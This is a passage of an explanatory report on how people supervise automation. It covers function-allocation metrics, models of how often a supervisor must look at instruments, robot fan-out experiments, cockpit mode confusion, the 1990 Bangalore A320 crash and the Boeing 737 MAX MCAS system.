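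Ijtsma and colleagues deliberately made the simulated agents perfect. If a division of work is too much even for a flawless controller, better training will not fix it, and designers can find this out before anyone builds the equipment. The simulation helps estimate how much monitoring a design requires, but it cannot show whether people would do it or how many errors they would catch.

### Eight metrics for a division of work

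A division of work can have other faults besides mismatches. Pritchett, Kim and Feigh (2014), in *Measuring human-automation function allocation*, propose eight metrics, which researchers can apply to computer models, to experiments with people in realistic simulators or to real operations. The Georgia Tech project measured them in a simulated cockpit roughly as follows:

| Metric | What the researchers looked at |
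|---|---|
| Workload | The number of actions the pilot has to perform, how long they take, and when there are too many at once |
| Mismatches between responsibility and authority | Functions the automation carries out and the pilot answers for, and the monitoring this adds |
| Coherence of the division | The share of functions that belong entirely to the pilot or entirely to the automation |
| Interruptions | How often the automation interrupts the pilot during a checklist or briefing |
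| Boundary conditions | How long the automation is in conditions where it cannot meet its targets |
| Stability of the pilot's work | The share of actions that the pilot could not predict, or could not predict the timing of |
| Adaptation to context | Whether the pilot can work in a way that suits the situation, for instance by doing only the essentials when busy |
| Mission performance | Engine thrust, time to land, and breaches of air traffic restrictions |

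The simulated aircraft was a Boeing 747-400 descending into Los Angeles. Johnson compares four arrangements. In the highly automated one, the controller's instructions go straight to the flight computer, which plans and flies the descent. In the mostly automated one, the pilot receives the instructions and programs the computer. In the mixed arrangement the computer looks after the route and the pilot sets the speeds and altitudes. In the mostly manual one the pilot sets the heading as well, although the autopilot still moves the controls. The project simulated 90 flights with each arrangement, including some with a late instruction to descend, an unexpected change of route or a strong tailwind. The averages for five of the measures were:

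| Measure | Highly automated | Mostly automated | Mixed | Mostly manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatched functions | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Pilot's actions per flight, with no limit on how many the pilot could handle at once | 543 | 544 | 902 | 773 |
| Functions belonging entirely to one party | 67% | 71% | 67% | 76% |
| Interruptions per flight | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.99 | 1.03 |
| Seconds per flight in which the aircraft needed to descend faster than its limit | 172 | 177 | 109 | 74 |

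None of the four arrangements is best on every measure. The highly automated one has the most mismatches but interrupts the pilot only about once in five flights, while the mostly manual one has no mismatches and about one interruption per flight. Sending the controller's instructions straight to the computer automates another function but hardly changes the number of actions, because the pilot has to check the instructions instead of receiving them.

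The mixed arrangement has only one mismatch but involves the most actions, because the pilot has to set the speeds and altitudes and also monitor the computer's handling of the route. The number of mismatches therefore does not show which arrangement is the most work. The number of actions also does not show how long the work takes. When Johnson added up the durations, the highly automated and mostly manual arrangements did not differ significantly. The type of work did change, and monitoring made up most of it in the two more automated arrangements.

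The late instruction to descend shows why a pilot responsible for the flight needs to know the automation's limits. The aircraft had to lose height quickly, but the flight computer held it to a preset rate of descent lower than it could manage. The simulated pilot could have changed the setting but did not notice it. The aircraft was more than 400 feet off its planned vertical path for over ten minutes in the two more automated arrangements, and for a little over seven minutes in the other two. With a tailwind, the more automated arrangements did better, because the computer corrected its targets continuously and the pilot could do so only occasionally.

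The project also varied how the pilot worked. A "strategic" pilot looked ahead for problems, a "tactical" pilot made routine checks, and an "opportunistic" pilot dealt only with what was immediately necessary. The strategic and tactical pilots did all the monitoring that the mismatches required, and the opportunistic pilot did none. The pilot also stopped monitoring when it reached a limit on how many actions could be in progress at once.

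Both outcomes follow from the model, in which the researchers defined the opportunistic pilot by a short list of essential checks and mostly gave monitoring a lower priority than other work. The outcomes show how much a design may depend on work that a busy pilot has good reason to postpone, but they are not evidence of what real pilots do. Feigh and Pritchett similarly warn that people may monitor less diligently than a design implicitly requires.

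Other results, such as the coherence percentages, also depend on the modellers' choices. The percentages come from a diagram of 21 functions, and a different diagram would give different figures. Johnson recommends comparing the simulated results with experiments on people. Until someone does, the metrics are better for comparing designs within one model than for predicting how hard a real pilot will have to work.

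### What responsibility requires of the supervisor

The mostly manual cockpit avoids mismatches only because Johnson assumes that regulators have certified the autopilot to control the heading, speed and rate of descent, which it does in all four arrangements. Johnson therefore treats the autopilot as responsible for these basic tasks as well as in charge of them.

Pritchett took a stricter view in 2024 and would call only two major systems on an airliner fully automated. One is the flight control computer, which converts the pilot's movements of the stick or yoke into movements of the control surfaces. The other is the digital controller that starts and manages the engines. Pilots cannot intervene in either during a flight, so regulators examine both especially closely, and pilots who suspect a fault can only decide not to take off. The person legally responsible has to monitor everything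 else, including the autopilot, and be ready to intervene. Pritchett says drivers using Tesla's Autopilot are in a similar position.

By this standard, the three basic tasks would count as mismatches in all four simulated cockpits, raising the totals from 3, 2, 1 and 0 to 6, 5, 4 and 3. The cockpits would rank in the same order, but the pilot would have three functions to supervise even in the mostly manual one.

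Pritchett argues that being responsible for a machine means actively monitoring it, often enough and in enough detail to intervene as fast as it can fail. When a supervisor misses a failure, people tend to blame complacency, as if paying attention would have been enough. Pritchett thinks researchers should first ask whether the supervisor could have recognised the failure from the information available at the time, and whether there was then enough time to react, take control and bring the situation back to normal. If the answer to either question is no, a more attentive supervisor probably could not have done better.

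It is also unclear what monitoring involves. A supervisor might look only at results, which requires enough experience to sense when something is wrong. The supervisor might also check the information going into the machine and whether its conclusions follow from that information, which comes close to doing the task a second time. Pritchett and her students found surprisingly little research on monitoring when they tried to model it. Their simulations had used empty placeholders for it, and a realistic replacement would need to specify which kind of checking the supervisor was doing.

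A supervisor may look at the right instrument and still lack the information to judge the reading. Pritchett gives the example of someone checking whether a small electric aircraft has enough charge for its next flight. The battery level means little to someone who doesn't know how much energy the flight will need, which depends on the wind, the load and the battery's temperature and condition. If only the person who planned the flight knows these things, a second person who checks the battery adds little protection.

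Monitoring can take more time than the automation saves. Pritchett cites research by Ijtsma on robots that help astronauts during spacewalks. The astronauts had to check the results of the robots' actions. In some cases, this and other interactions with the robots took more of their time than doing the work themselves would have.

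## Calculating how often a supervisor must look

By Pritchett's standard, a person responsible for a machine has to monitor it often enough to intervene as fast as it can fail. Psychologists and engineers have been trying since the 1950s to calculate how often that is. Most of their models start from the fact that a person can read only one instrument at a time. The models give the rate at which a person should look, but people often don't keep to it.

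### Senders's rule for dials

The psychologist John Senders took his rule for how often an observer must look from communication engineering. The bandwidth of a signal, *W*, is the frequency of its fastest movements, in cycles per second. According to the sampling theorem, 2*W* evenly spaced readings a second are enough to reconstruct the signal. If the fastest movements of a needle take 20 seconds to go up and down, *W* is 0.05, and the observer has to look every ten seconds.

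Senders, Elkind and colleagues (1966) tested the rule in *An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers* by filming people's eyes as they monitored six dials. The bandwidths added up to 1.2 cycles per second, so the rule required 2.4 looks a second. At about 0.4 seconds a look, monitoring the dials would have taken up 96 per cent of the observer's time.

Two of the five recordings had technical faults, which left three people with usable results. If someone reads the same dial twice in a row, the film shows only one long look, so Senders and colleagues adjusted the counts upwards to allow for this. In looks per minute, the averages were:

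| Bandwidth (cycles per second) | Looks the rule requires | Looks observed, after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 3.6 | 13.3 |
| 0.05 | 6.0 | 14.8 |
| 0.12 | 14.4 | 19.0 |
| 0.20 | 24.0 | 25.5 |
| 0.32 | 38.4 | 35.8 |
| 0.48 | 57.6 | 49.4 |

People looked more often at faster dials, but the differences were smaller than the rule predicts. They looked at the slowest dial nearly four times as often as necessary, and at the fastest about 14 per cent less often than necessary. Senders and colleagues suggest that people forget a reading within a few seconds and have to look again, and that the fast needles moved predictably enough to need fewer looks. The signals may also have differed slightly in strength. In an earlier study of five people with four dials, the number of looks rose a little more steeply with bandwidth than the rule requires.

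Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter (2018), in *Visual sampling processes revisited*, repeated Senders's work with modern eye-tracking, and *On Senders's models of visual sampling behavior* reports that the original findings held up. However, Moray (1980), in *Human Information Processing and Supervisory Control*, mentions a similar experiment that did not show the same pattern. The experimenter suspected that people follow the rule only when they are working close to their limit, and that with time to spare they adopt deliberate but less efficient strategies. Supervisors of reliable automation often have time to spare, so the rule may not apply to them.

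One of the technical faults kept the fastest dial still throughout one woman's session, and nobody noticed until afterwards. She looked at it 20 times in the first minute, 12 times in the second and not at all in the tenth. This is efficient if the dial has nothing to show, but a supervisor who has stopped looking will not see it start moving again. Moray warns that operators may come to treat very rare events as impossible and stop checking for them. He suggests that where operators call up readings on a screen, the computer could log what they check and remind them of anything they have not checked for a long time.

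Senders and colleagues also tested whether people save effort when two dials show nearly the same thing. They correlated the signals on two of the dials at 0.9, so reading one gave a good idea of the other. The five observers spent only about 7 per cent less time on the pair than two unrelated dials would have needed, and only one of them noticed the connection. A pilot who understands how speed and altitude affect each other would probably do better, but a designer should not assume that supervisors will discover such connections by themselves.

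### Instruments in a queue

The 2*W* rule is for someone who wants to follow every movement of the needle. A supervisor usually needs to know only whether the needle has passed a limit. The closer it was to the limit at the last look, the sooner the supervisor should look again. Senders later included this in what he called conditional sampling. His rule still treats all instruments as equally important, but for a pilot close to the ground, an error in altitude matters more than an equally likely error in heading.

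Jaime Carbonell, who worked with Senders, modelled the instruments as customers in a queue, with the pilot's eye as the only server. The longer an instrument has gone unread, the more likely it is to have passed its limit, so its priority rises with time. Its priority also depends on how serious it would be to miss the problem. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that the altitude is out of bounds, with a severity of 10, and a 5 per cent chance that the heading is, with a severity of 2. Multiplying probability by severity gives 0.2 for the altitude and 0.1 for the heading, so the pilot should look at the altimeter first, although the heading is more likely to be out of bounds.

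Senders, Carbonell and Ward (1969), in *Human Visual Sampling Processes*, compared the model with the eye movements of three pilots in a flight simulator. They ran it for seven stretches of flight, including turns and landing approaches, and had it choose an instrument every 0.4 seconds. The model accounted for more than 95 per cent of the variation in how the pilots divided their looks among the instruments. Its predictions of each instrument's share were off by an average of 1 to 3.5 percentage points, depending on the run. It consistently did better than the bandwidth rule, which was weakest on the landing approach.

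The fit is this close partly because of how the researchers set up the model. They took the costs and limits from questionnaires that the pilots filled in after flying, and adjusted other values for each pilot and phase of flight. One pilot had erased his first costs for the landing and written in new ones. The new costs gave poor results, so the researchers used the erased ones, which were still legible. The comparison also covered only each instrument's share of the looks, not their order. The results show that pilots' looks are consistent with a sensible weighing of risks. They are weaker evidence that an engineer could predict the looks in advance, and Senders and colleagues thought it too early to use the model for design. For a new aircraft, which no pilot has flown, they recommend using the bandwidth rule instead.

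### Weighing a look against its cost

Sheridan asked when a look is worth taking. As Moray explains it, each look has a cost, so spacing looks out lowers the cost per unit of time. But a reading becomes less useful as it ages, until it is no better than the instrument's long-run average for estimating the present state. The best time for the next look is when the remaining value of the last reading exceeds the cost per unit of time by the largest amount. With several instruments, the cost of looking at one includes the chance of missing something on another.

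The people Sheridan and William Rouse tested on tasks of this kind did worse than the model because they used too little of the available information to predict what would happen next. Moray finds it more surprising that people come anywhere near the best possible performance, since they would first have to learn how every signal behaves and the consequences of every mistake.

A simpler version of the same trade-off gives a formula for how often to inspect a machine. The figures here are invented for illustration. A water company lets a computer adjust a chemical pump within set limits. It costs an operator *c* = £1 in working time to look at the pump. The computer crosses the limits at a rate of *r* = 0.1 times an hour, or once in ten hours, and each crossing wastes *k* = £20 of chemicals an hour until the operator notices it. If the operator looks every *T* hours, looking costs *c*/*T*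 an hour. A crossing happens on average halfway between two looks and so lasts for *T*/2 hours, which gives

total cost per hour = *c*/*T* + *rkT*/2.

| Time between looks | Cost of looking, per hour | Cost of unnoticed crossings, per hour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | £2.00 | £0.50 | £2.50 |
| 1 hour | £1.00 | £1.00 | £2.00 |
| 2 hours | £0.50 | £2.00 | £2.50 |

The total is lowest when the two costs are equal, which happens at

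best interval ≈ √(2*c*/(*rk*)) = √(2/(0.1 × 20)) = 1 hour.

The formula is approximate because it assumes that crossings are too rare for two to occur between looks. If the computer crossed the limits four times as often, at *r* = 0.4, the best interval would be half an hour, so the supervisor would need to look only twice as often.

#### When the supervisor is unsure of the rate

An operator with a new pump may not know whether *r* is 0.1 or 0.4. If both are equally likely, the best choice is to use the average, 0.25, and look about every 38 minutes. The expected cost is £3.16 an hour, compared with £3.00 for an operator who knew the true rate and chose the interval to match. With these figures, not knowing the rate therefore adds only £0.16 an hour. Experience also reduces the uncertainty. After five hours without a crossing, the lower rate has become much more likely, and the best interval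 lengthens to about 48 minutes.

Monitoring costs more when the operator is unsure what the computer is allowed to do. Suppose the operator can see how the pump is set but has to search several documents to find out whether the setting is permitted, so that each look costs £4 instead of £1. With *r* back at 0.1, the best interval rises from one hour to two, and the total cost doubles from £2 to £4 an hour. The operator looks half as often but spends twice as much time on monitoring, and crossings go unnoticed for twice as long. If this is right, making an authority boundary easier to check would reduce monitoring load and help the operator catch problems sooner.

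#### Adding an alarm

An alarm at the boundary reduces the number of crossings that the operator has to find by looking. If it catches 95 per cent of them at once, the rate of unnoticed crossings falls from 0.1 an hour to 0.005, and the best interval between looks rises to about four and a half hours. Looking and missed crossings together then cost about 45 pence an hour instead of £2. With a perfect alarm the operator would not need to look for crossings, though somebody would still have to check that the alarm worked.

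False alarms reduce the saving. If the operator has to look at the pump every time the alarm sounds, each false alarm costs £1. With more than about one and a half false alarms an hour, the company would be better off having no alarm and getting the operator to look once an hour.

The formula also assumes the damage builds up steadily. If a crossing ruined the whole tank after ten minutes, an operator who looked once an hour would catch only one crossing in six before it was too late. To catch them all, the operator would have to look at least every ten minutes, however rare crossings were, and more often to leave time to respond.

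### Many tasks at once

A supervisor usually has to act on some of what the looks reveal, and these actions compete for time. Tulga, who worked with Sheridan, studied this by having people watch several queues of tasks that differed in value and duration. Participants had to choose which queue to serve to earn as much as possible.

Doing the less valuable task first can earn more points overall. Suppose task A is worth 10 points and is due in ten minutes, task B is worth 6 points and is due in five, and each takes four minutes. Starting with A earns only 10 points, because B can't then be finished by its deadline. Starting with B leaves time to finish both and earns 16.

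According to Moray, Tulga found that people with little to do picked one task after another without planning a sequence, because planning felt harder and gained them nothing when there was time for every task. As the load grew, they reasonably concentrated on the busy queues and put off those with time to spare. But they also took less account of what was coming, even though the display let them predict some of it and planning would have helped most under heavy load.

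Tulga also asked people to rate their workload. Once they had more to do than they could manage, both their ratings and their performance fell. Moray concludes that they had started to accept less accurate work. A designer who relied on ratings alone could therefore fail to notice that a supervisor was overloaded.

Air traffic controllers also lower their standards in a sense, but more deliberately. Moray cites research in which controllers monitored fewer details of each aircraft as traffic increased. If the workload was still too high, they called in a colleague, refused to take more aircraft, or made the aircraft fly in a rigid pattern. A rigid pattern reduces monitoring load by limiting what the aircraft may do, and so the ways it can surprise the controller.

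### How many machines one person can supervise

For a person in charge of several robots, researchers often use an estimate called fan-out. Neglect time is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long the operator then needs to get it going again. While one robot works alone, the operator can attend to others, so

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1.

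Suppose each robot can work alone for eight minutes and then needs two minutes of help. The operator can help four other robots while the first works alone, so the fan-out is 8/2 + 1 = 5.

This works only if the robots need help in turn. In practice two may get stuck at once, and one has to wait. A robot may also wait because the operator has not noticed that it is stuck. Mary Cummings, an engineer who studies the control of multiple unmanned vehicles, therefore adds waiting time to the formula:

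corrected fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1.

If each robot waits an average of 90 seconds for the operator to finish with another robot and 30 seconds to be noticed, the waiting time is two minutes and the fan-out drops to 8/(2 + 2) + 1 = 3. The correction is difficult to apply in advance because waiting time depends on the number of robots, so someone has to measure or simulate it for each team size.

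Neglect time also depends on the authority boundary. If the same robot needed approval after every two minutes of work, and each approval took two minutes, the fan-out would be 2/2 + 1 = 2, however capable the robot was. The same limit applies to a person who approves the actions of several AI agents.

The word "neglect" also implies that the operator may ignore the robot while it works. An operator who is responsible for what the robot does may not be free to do so. Suppose the operator has to check each robot for 15 seconds in every minute that it works alone. Over a ten-minute cycle, each robot takes two minutes of help and two minutes of checking. Even with no waiting, the operator has time for only two robots instead of five.

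*Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control of Multiple Robots* (Crandall, Cummings and colleagues, 2011) shows what happens when one person supervises too many robots. Sixteen people each supervised teams of two, four, six and eight simulated robots, which had eight minutes to collect objects from a building. The operator told each robot where to go and helped it pick up objects, which in the simulation meant finding a city on a map. The score was the number of objects collected minus the number of robots still inside when time ran out.

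Scores were highest with four to six robots. With eight, people collected no more objects but lost more robots. They could have matched the six-robot score by leaving two robots outside, but only three of the sixteen did this. Most sent in more robots than they could handle, and in the last minute had to rush some out empty-handed. A supervisor's capacity is therefore only part of the problem, because people may not recognise when they have reached it.

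The limit also varies greatly between tasks. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, describe an experiment in which people redirected missiles in flight. Performance was clearly worse with 16 missiles than with 8 or 12. People could handle more missiles than robots in the building, probably because the missiles needed only high-level instructions, while the robots needed regular help.

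Crandall and colleagues developed a model to calculate which robot needs attention next and tried it in a second experiment. They concluded that its advice should guide operators' decisions, not determine them, because small changes in the situation can make the advice wrong and operators need room to use their own judgement.

### Sharing the robots or dividing them

When there are too many robots for one person, two people can either divide them or share them all. In theory, sharing is more efficient. If three of one operator's robots are stuck and none of the other's are, dividing the robots leaves two waiting while one operator has nothing to do, whereas sharing lets both operators help. Queueing theory shows that a common queue has a shorter average wait than separate queues when requests arrive at random and the operators work equally fast.

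In *Modeling Teamwork in Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, Gao, Cummings and Solovey compared the two arrangements using 24 simulated robots searching for disaster victims. They put 48 people in pairs. In half the pairs, both people could see and control all 24 robots. In the other half, each person had 12 robots and could not see video from their partner's robots. The robots explored on their own while the operators watched the video, steered a robot by hand if necessary and marked victims on a map. Each pair did three 25-minute sessions.

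Sharing made no significant difference to how many victims the pairs found, how many they missed or how many errors they made. It did affect the work:

| Measure | Shared all 24 | Had 12 each |
|---|---|---|
| Time each person spent steering by hand, per session | 1,055 seconds | 1,167 seconds |
| Time each pair spent talking, per session | 178 seconds | 53 seconds |
| Marks deleted from the map | 8.3 | 6.0 |

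The difference in deleted marks was not quite statistically significant. People who shared also rated their workload lower, especially for effort and frustration. Among the pairs who shared, those who talked more made fewer errors. Partners may have been catching each other's mistakes, or better pairs may have talked more.

Gao and colleagues think that partners who shared the robots were backing each other up. In these pairs, the busier partner reported less workload than the busier partner in pairs who divided the robots, while the less busy partners' ratings did not differ significantly. Partners' performance also differed more when they shared, as one would expect if the better one took on more of the work. Some people may instead have relaxed because they assumed their partner was watching. If so, the less busy partner's workload ratings should have fallen too. There was no clear sign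 of this, but an experiment with only twelve pairs in each group could easily miss it.

People steered by hand for 70 to 78 per cent of a 1,500-second session, although the robots were supposed to need help only occasionally. The operators were closer to drivers than to supervisors. This limits what can be concluded from the result, because sharing might matter more, or less, with robots that mostly need watching.

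Gao and colleagues also tested a prompt to move on. In some sessions a beep and a message told operators when they had spent more than 30 seconds on one robot, and in others the computer switched them to a different robot five seconds later. Without prompts, pairs who had divided the robots took an average of 103 seconds to mark a victim on the map after the victim appeared on camera. The average was 88 seconds with the suggestion and 129 with the forced switch. Gao and colleagues suspect that the forced switch interrupted people, who then needed time to work out what the new robot was doing. This fits Crandall and colleagues' advice to guide operators rather than dictate to them.

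Sharing works only if the partners can tell who is doing what. In this experiment, a label on each robot's video showed whether the robot was running by itself or under someone's control. If both partners tried to steer the same robot, they had to resolve the conflict by talking. The division of work was therefore fairly clear, whether it was fixed in advance or updated on the screen as it changed. Without the labels, partners who shared robots might have spent much of their time checking on each other as well as on the robots, but Gao and colleagues did not test this.

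## Losing track of what cockpit automation is doing

Airline pilots have labels for the autopilot and autothrottle, much like those on the robots' videos, but there are many more of them and they change throughout the flight. Each label names a mode, a setting that determines how a machine behaves and interprets commands. *Autoflight Audit* (Rosenkrans, 2008) cites Boeing researchers who put the number of modes on a typical airliner at about 25. The mode determines what the automation may do at that moment, so a pilot who is wrong about the mode is probably wrong about the authority boundary too.

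Andre and Degani (1997), in *Do You Know What Mode You're In?*, give a household example of a mode error, an action that would be right in one mode but is wrong in the current one. Someone is watching a film on a video recorder when the phone rings, and presses "mute" on a remote control that works several machines. Nothing happens, because the remote is still in video mode and responds to "mute" only in television mode. The remote has no light to show its mode, so the viewer has to remember which button they pressed last. Mode awareness means knowing which mode is active and what the machine will do next.

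### How modes blur the boundary

The same input can have very different effects in different modes. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, describe an airliner in which pilots use one display to enter either a vertical speed or an angle of descent. An entry of 2,500 feet per minute looks almost the same there as one of 2.5 degrees. At a ground speed of 140 knots, an angle of 2.5 degrees means losing about 620 feet a minute, so a pilot who intended the angle but entered the vertical speed would descend about four times as fast as intended. Investigators of a 1992 Airbus A320 crash in France concluded that the crew had commanded an abnormally fast descent because they were mistaken about the vertical mode.

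The automation can also change mode without a command from the pilot. It does this routinely to level off at a target altitude, and may also do it for protection. For example, if the pilot of a Boeing 737-300 selects too steep a climb, the system abandons the selected rate and changes to a mode that keeps the speed safe. To predict what the aircraft will do next, the pilot has to know these rules as well as the current mode. Rosenkrans mentions a 1995 simulator experiment in which researchers triggered vertical mode changes that the pilots had not commanded. The display showed each change in the normal way, but 11 of the 12 pilots strayed significantly from the intended path.

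Pilots also have to look in several places. On the 737-300 they type routes and targets into one unit, select modes on a separate panel, and read the active modes on the display that shows the aircraft's attitude. When a mode changes, a green box appears briefly around its name, but the Boeing researchers found that pilots miss 30 to 40 per cent of the changes. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, report that crews generally discover a misunderstanding from the aircraft's behaviour, not from the displays. They notice, for example, that the aircraft has flown past the point where it should have started to descend. By then there may be little time to correct the problem.

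### Twenty pilots in a simulator

Nadine Sarter and David Woods, who had described the double bind in 1985, tested how well pilots understood the 737-300's Flight Management System, which can be programmed to fly a route from take-off to landing. Fourteen of the 20 airline pilots in the study already flew automated cockpits, averaging about 1,000 hours in them. The other six were finishing their training for the aircraft.

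Each pilot flew from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a simulator, which took about 60 minutes because the researchers sped up the quiet stretches. An instructor played both the other pilot and air traffic control. An observer sat behind them, took notes and introduced failures. Sarter and Woods had designed the flight around events that would show whether the pilot knew:

- **Who was in charge.** Just before take-off, the instructor asked how the pilot would abort it at 40 knots. The researchers also watched whether pilots who entered a new target remembered to activate a mode that would use it.
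- **Which targets were active.** The instructor set a pointer on the engine display to the wrong thrust value and asked which value the autothrottle would follow. Later the instructor pulled on the control column during a climb, which overrode the current mode, and the pilot had to say whether the aircraft would still level off at the selected altitude.
- **What would happen next.** Before the aircraft levelled off or made another change, the instructor asked which mode names would appear on the display.

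#### Aborting the take-off

At the start of a take-off, the pilot moves the throttles forward and presses a button. The autothrottle then moves them to the take-off setting and keeps driving them towards it until the aircraft reaches 64 knots. If the pilot pulls the throttles back at 40 knots and lets go, they move forward again. At 64 knots the mode changes, and the throttles stay wherever the pilot puts them. A pilot who wants to stop the take-off below 64 knots has to disconnect the autothrottle.

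Sixteen of the 20 pilots said they would pull the throttles back, reverse the engines' thrust and brake, but did not mention disconnecting the autothrottle. When the instructor asked whether they would also disconnect it, three realised their mistake, and two were unsure and said they would hold the throttles back "just in case". Only four pilots gave the right answer immediately, and one of them thought disconnecting the autothrottle was just standard procedure and did not know the reason.

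The pilots only described what they would do. In a real aborted take-off, some might have felt the throttles move and held them in place. Sarter and Woods doubted this, because a pilot who does not expect the throttles to advance has no reason to hold them. Either way, pilots who believed that pulling the throttles back gave them control of the thrust were wrong about their own authority.

#### Routine and unusual tasks

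The pilots did much better at everyday work:

| Task or question | Result |
|---|---|
| Change the route, enter a holding pattern, or set altitude limits along the route | Fewer than six of the 20 had any difficulty with each |
| Abort the take-off at 40 knots | 4 of 20 disconnected the autothrottle without prompting |
| Name the two main mode indications during take-off | 5 of 20 named both |
| Give the height at which the go-around mode becomes available | 5 of 20 knew it |
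| Leave the automatic approach mode once it is following the runway's guidance signals | 3 of 20 knew all three ways, and 7 knew none |

A pilot might need to leave the approach mode quickly to avoid another aircraft. Seven pilots suggested at least one method that would work and at least one that would not, such as pressing the approach button again. In an emergency they might have tried the wrong one first.

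During the approach, the researchers also switched off the signal that guides the aircraft down to the runway. The guidance symbols disappeared from the main display, but no warning appeared there. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking straight at the display.

Experience helped with some things. Five of the six trainees entered a new target at least once without activating a mode to reach it, compared with two of the 14 experienced pilots. But some experienced pilots also had gaps in their knowledge that normal flying had never exposed. One participant said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." Sarter and Woods suggest that pilots get by with a few familiar methods and so rarely find out what they have misunderstood.

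The study measured pilots' knowledge and awareness, not their workload. It used no workload ratings or secondary tasks, and the researchers told the pilots not to hurry. They also didn't compare this cockpit with one whose modes were easier to follow. The results show that pilots can operate automation competently without knowing the limits of its authority, but not how much harder this makes their work. Sarter and Woods argue that the extra work of tracking modes tends to come when pilots are already busy. This is plausible, but confirming it would require a different experiment.

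### The crash at Bangalore

On 14 February 1990, an Indian Airlines Airbus A320 crashed on a golf course just short of the runway at Bangalore, killing 92 of the 146 people on board. Sarter and Woods cite the crash as an example of a pilot activating a mode without realising it.

The aircraft was in open descent mode, which keeps the engines at idle and controls speed by raising or lowering the nose. This mode is normal when descending from cruising height. Close to the ground, the aircraft should be in speed mode, in which the autothrust system (Airbus's equivalent of the autothrottle) adjusts the engines to hold the target speed.

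Sarter and Woods list three routes into open descent:

1. Select a lower altitude and pull the altitude knob.
2. Pull the speed knob while the aircraft is in a mode called "expedite".
3. Select a lower altitude while the aircraft is levelling off at the previous one.

On the third route, turning the altitude knob is enough if the aircraft is already levelling off. Otherwise, the same turn only stores a new target. The pilot therefore has to know whether levelling-off has begun. On this aircraft, it began within 200 feet of the target.

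#### The last 38 seconds

The pilot flying was on a check flight to qualify as captain, and the check pilot beside him operated the control panel. The autopilot was off, but the autothrust was on. *Airbus A320-231*, the US Federal Aviation Administration's study of the accident, reconstructs the sequence from the flight recorders. The target speed was 132 knots.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (knots) | What happened |
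|---|---|---|
| 38 | 136 | The aircraft started to level off, probably because the check pilot had earlier selected 3,300 feet. Three seconds later the pilot flying asked for a descent of 700 feet per minute, and the engines went to idle. |
| 24 | 125 | The check pilot said, "You are descending on idle open descent, ha, all this time." |
| 14 | 118 | The aircraft was 200 feet above the ground, with the engines still at idle. |
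| 7 | 106 | An automatic protection system had just commanded full thrust, and the pilot flying pushed the thrust levers forward. The engines needed about eight seconds to reach full power. |
| 0 | 113 | The aircraft hit the golf course. |

The court of inquiry could not establish how the aircraft got into open descent, because the recorders did not store the control panel settings. The Indian government thought the check pilot had probably turned the wrong knob and selected an altitude of 700 feet instead of a vertical speed of 700 feet per minute. Because the aircraft was levelling off at the time, this would be the third route. Sarter and Woods also attribute the open descent to the third route, but with more confidence than the court.

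Two other parts of their account do not match the recorder data. The pilot was flying by hand and the speed fell by 26 knots, but they write that the automation descended too steeply in order to hold the target speed. The check pilot named the mode 24 seconds before impact, whereas they write that the crew discovered it only ten seconds before.

The earlier discovery matters because the crew still had time to recover. The court concluded that they could have saved the aircraft by pushing the thrust levers fully forward up to about ten seconds before impact. They could also have switched off both flight directors, the displays that show a pilot where to point the nose, 13 to 18 seconds before impact, which would have returned the autothrust to speed mode. The pilot flying switched off his own, but the check pilot's stayed on, which was enough to keep the engines at idle. The pilots had correctly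 identified the mode but did not act in time on what it meant for the engines.

#### What the crew could see

In the Government of India's *Indian Airlines Accident Report* (2022), a transcript published by the FAA, the court noted that there was no warning when the autothrust reduced the engines to idle. The display showed open descent in green, although that mode was dangerous so close to the ground. The thrust levers did not move with the engine power, so the pilots had to read the power from a display.

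The government placed more weight on the crew's failure to watch their speed, which was clearly displayed. It rejected several proposals for extra warnings, arguing that too many would confuse pilots during landing. By Pritchett's test, more attentive supervisors could have done better, because the information was available and there was time to act on it. But the government also thought the pilots had probably stopped monitoring the speed because they were trying to work out why the aircraft was in open descent. If so, the unclear mode gave them an extra task when they needed to be watching the speed.

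Airbus later changed the automation as well as its advice to pilots. One modification returns the aircraft to speed mode when it gets too slow. The court also wanted to close the third route by requiring pilots to pull the altitude knob. The government replied that this change was already under way. With fewer exceptions to remember, pilots have less to check each time they turn a knob.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

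The pilots at Bangalore could read the name of the mode, but the crew of a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX in October 2018 were fighting an automatic system that their manuals did not mention. The aircraft crashed in Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board.

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push the nose up when the angle between the wings and the oncoming air was already high. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which lowers the nose by moving the horizontal tail. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing later extended MCAS to lower speeds. The Anchorage Daily News article *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design certification* (2019) reports that Boeing also increased MCAS's authority over the tail from 0.6 degrees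 of movement to 2.5.

The limit applied to each activation, but MCAS could activate repeatedly. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the sensor still showed a high angle, MCAS moved the tail again five seconds later. Like the autothrottle at the start of a take-off, it resumed after the pilot had corrected it. To disable it, the crew had to use a separate pair of cut-out switches. The South China Morning Post's *Indonesia's Lion Air crash report calls for redesign of Boeing 737 MAX* describes a simulator test in which nobody countered MCAS and the control column was too heavy to move after two activations.

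The description Boeing gave the regulator did not keep up with these changes. A panel of international regulators, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, concluded in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that the description lacked full details of when MCAS activated and how strongly it could push the nose down. Pilots received even less information. Neither the flight manuals nor the training covered MCAS, according to the investigation's findings as listed in a presentation by the Norwegian research institute SINTEF (2020).

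#### Alerts and workload

On the Lion Air flight, the left-hand sensor read about 20 degrees too high, which set off MCAS. The error also set off a stall warning that shakes the control column, and alerts that the two sides' speed and altitude readings disagreed. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes, and the crew countered all but the last few.

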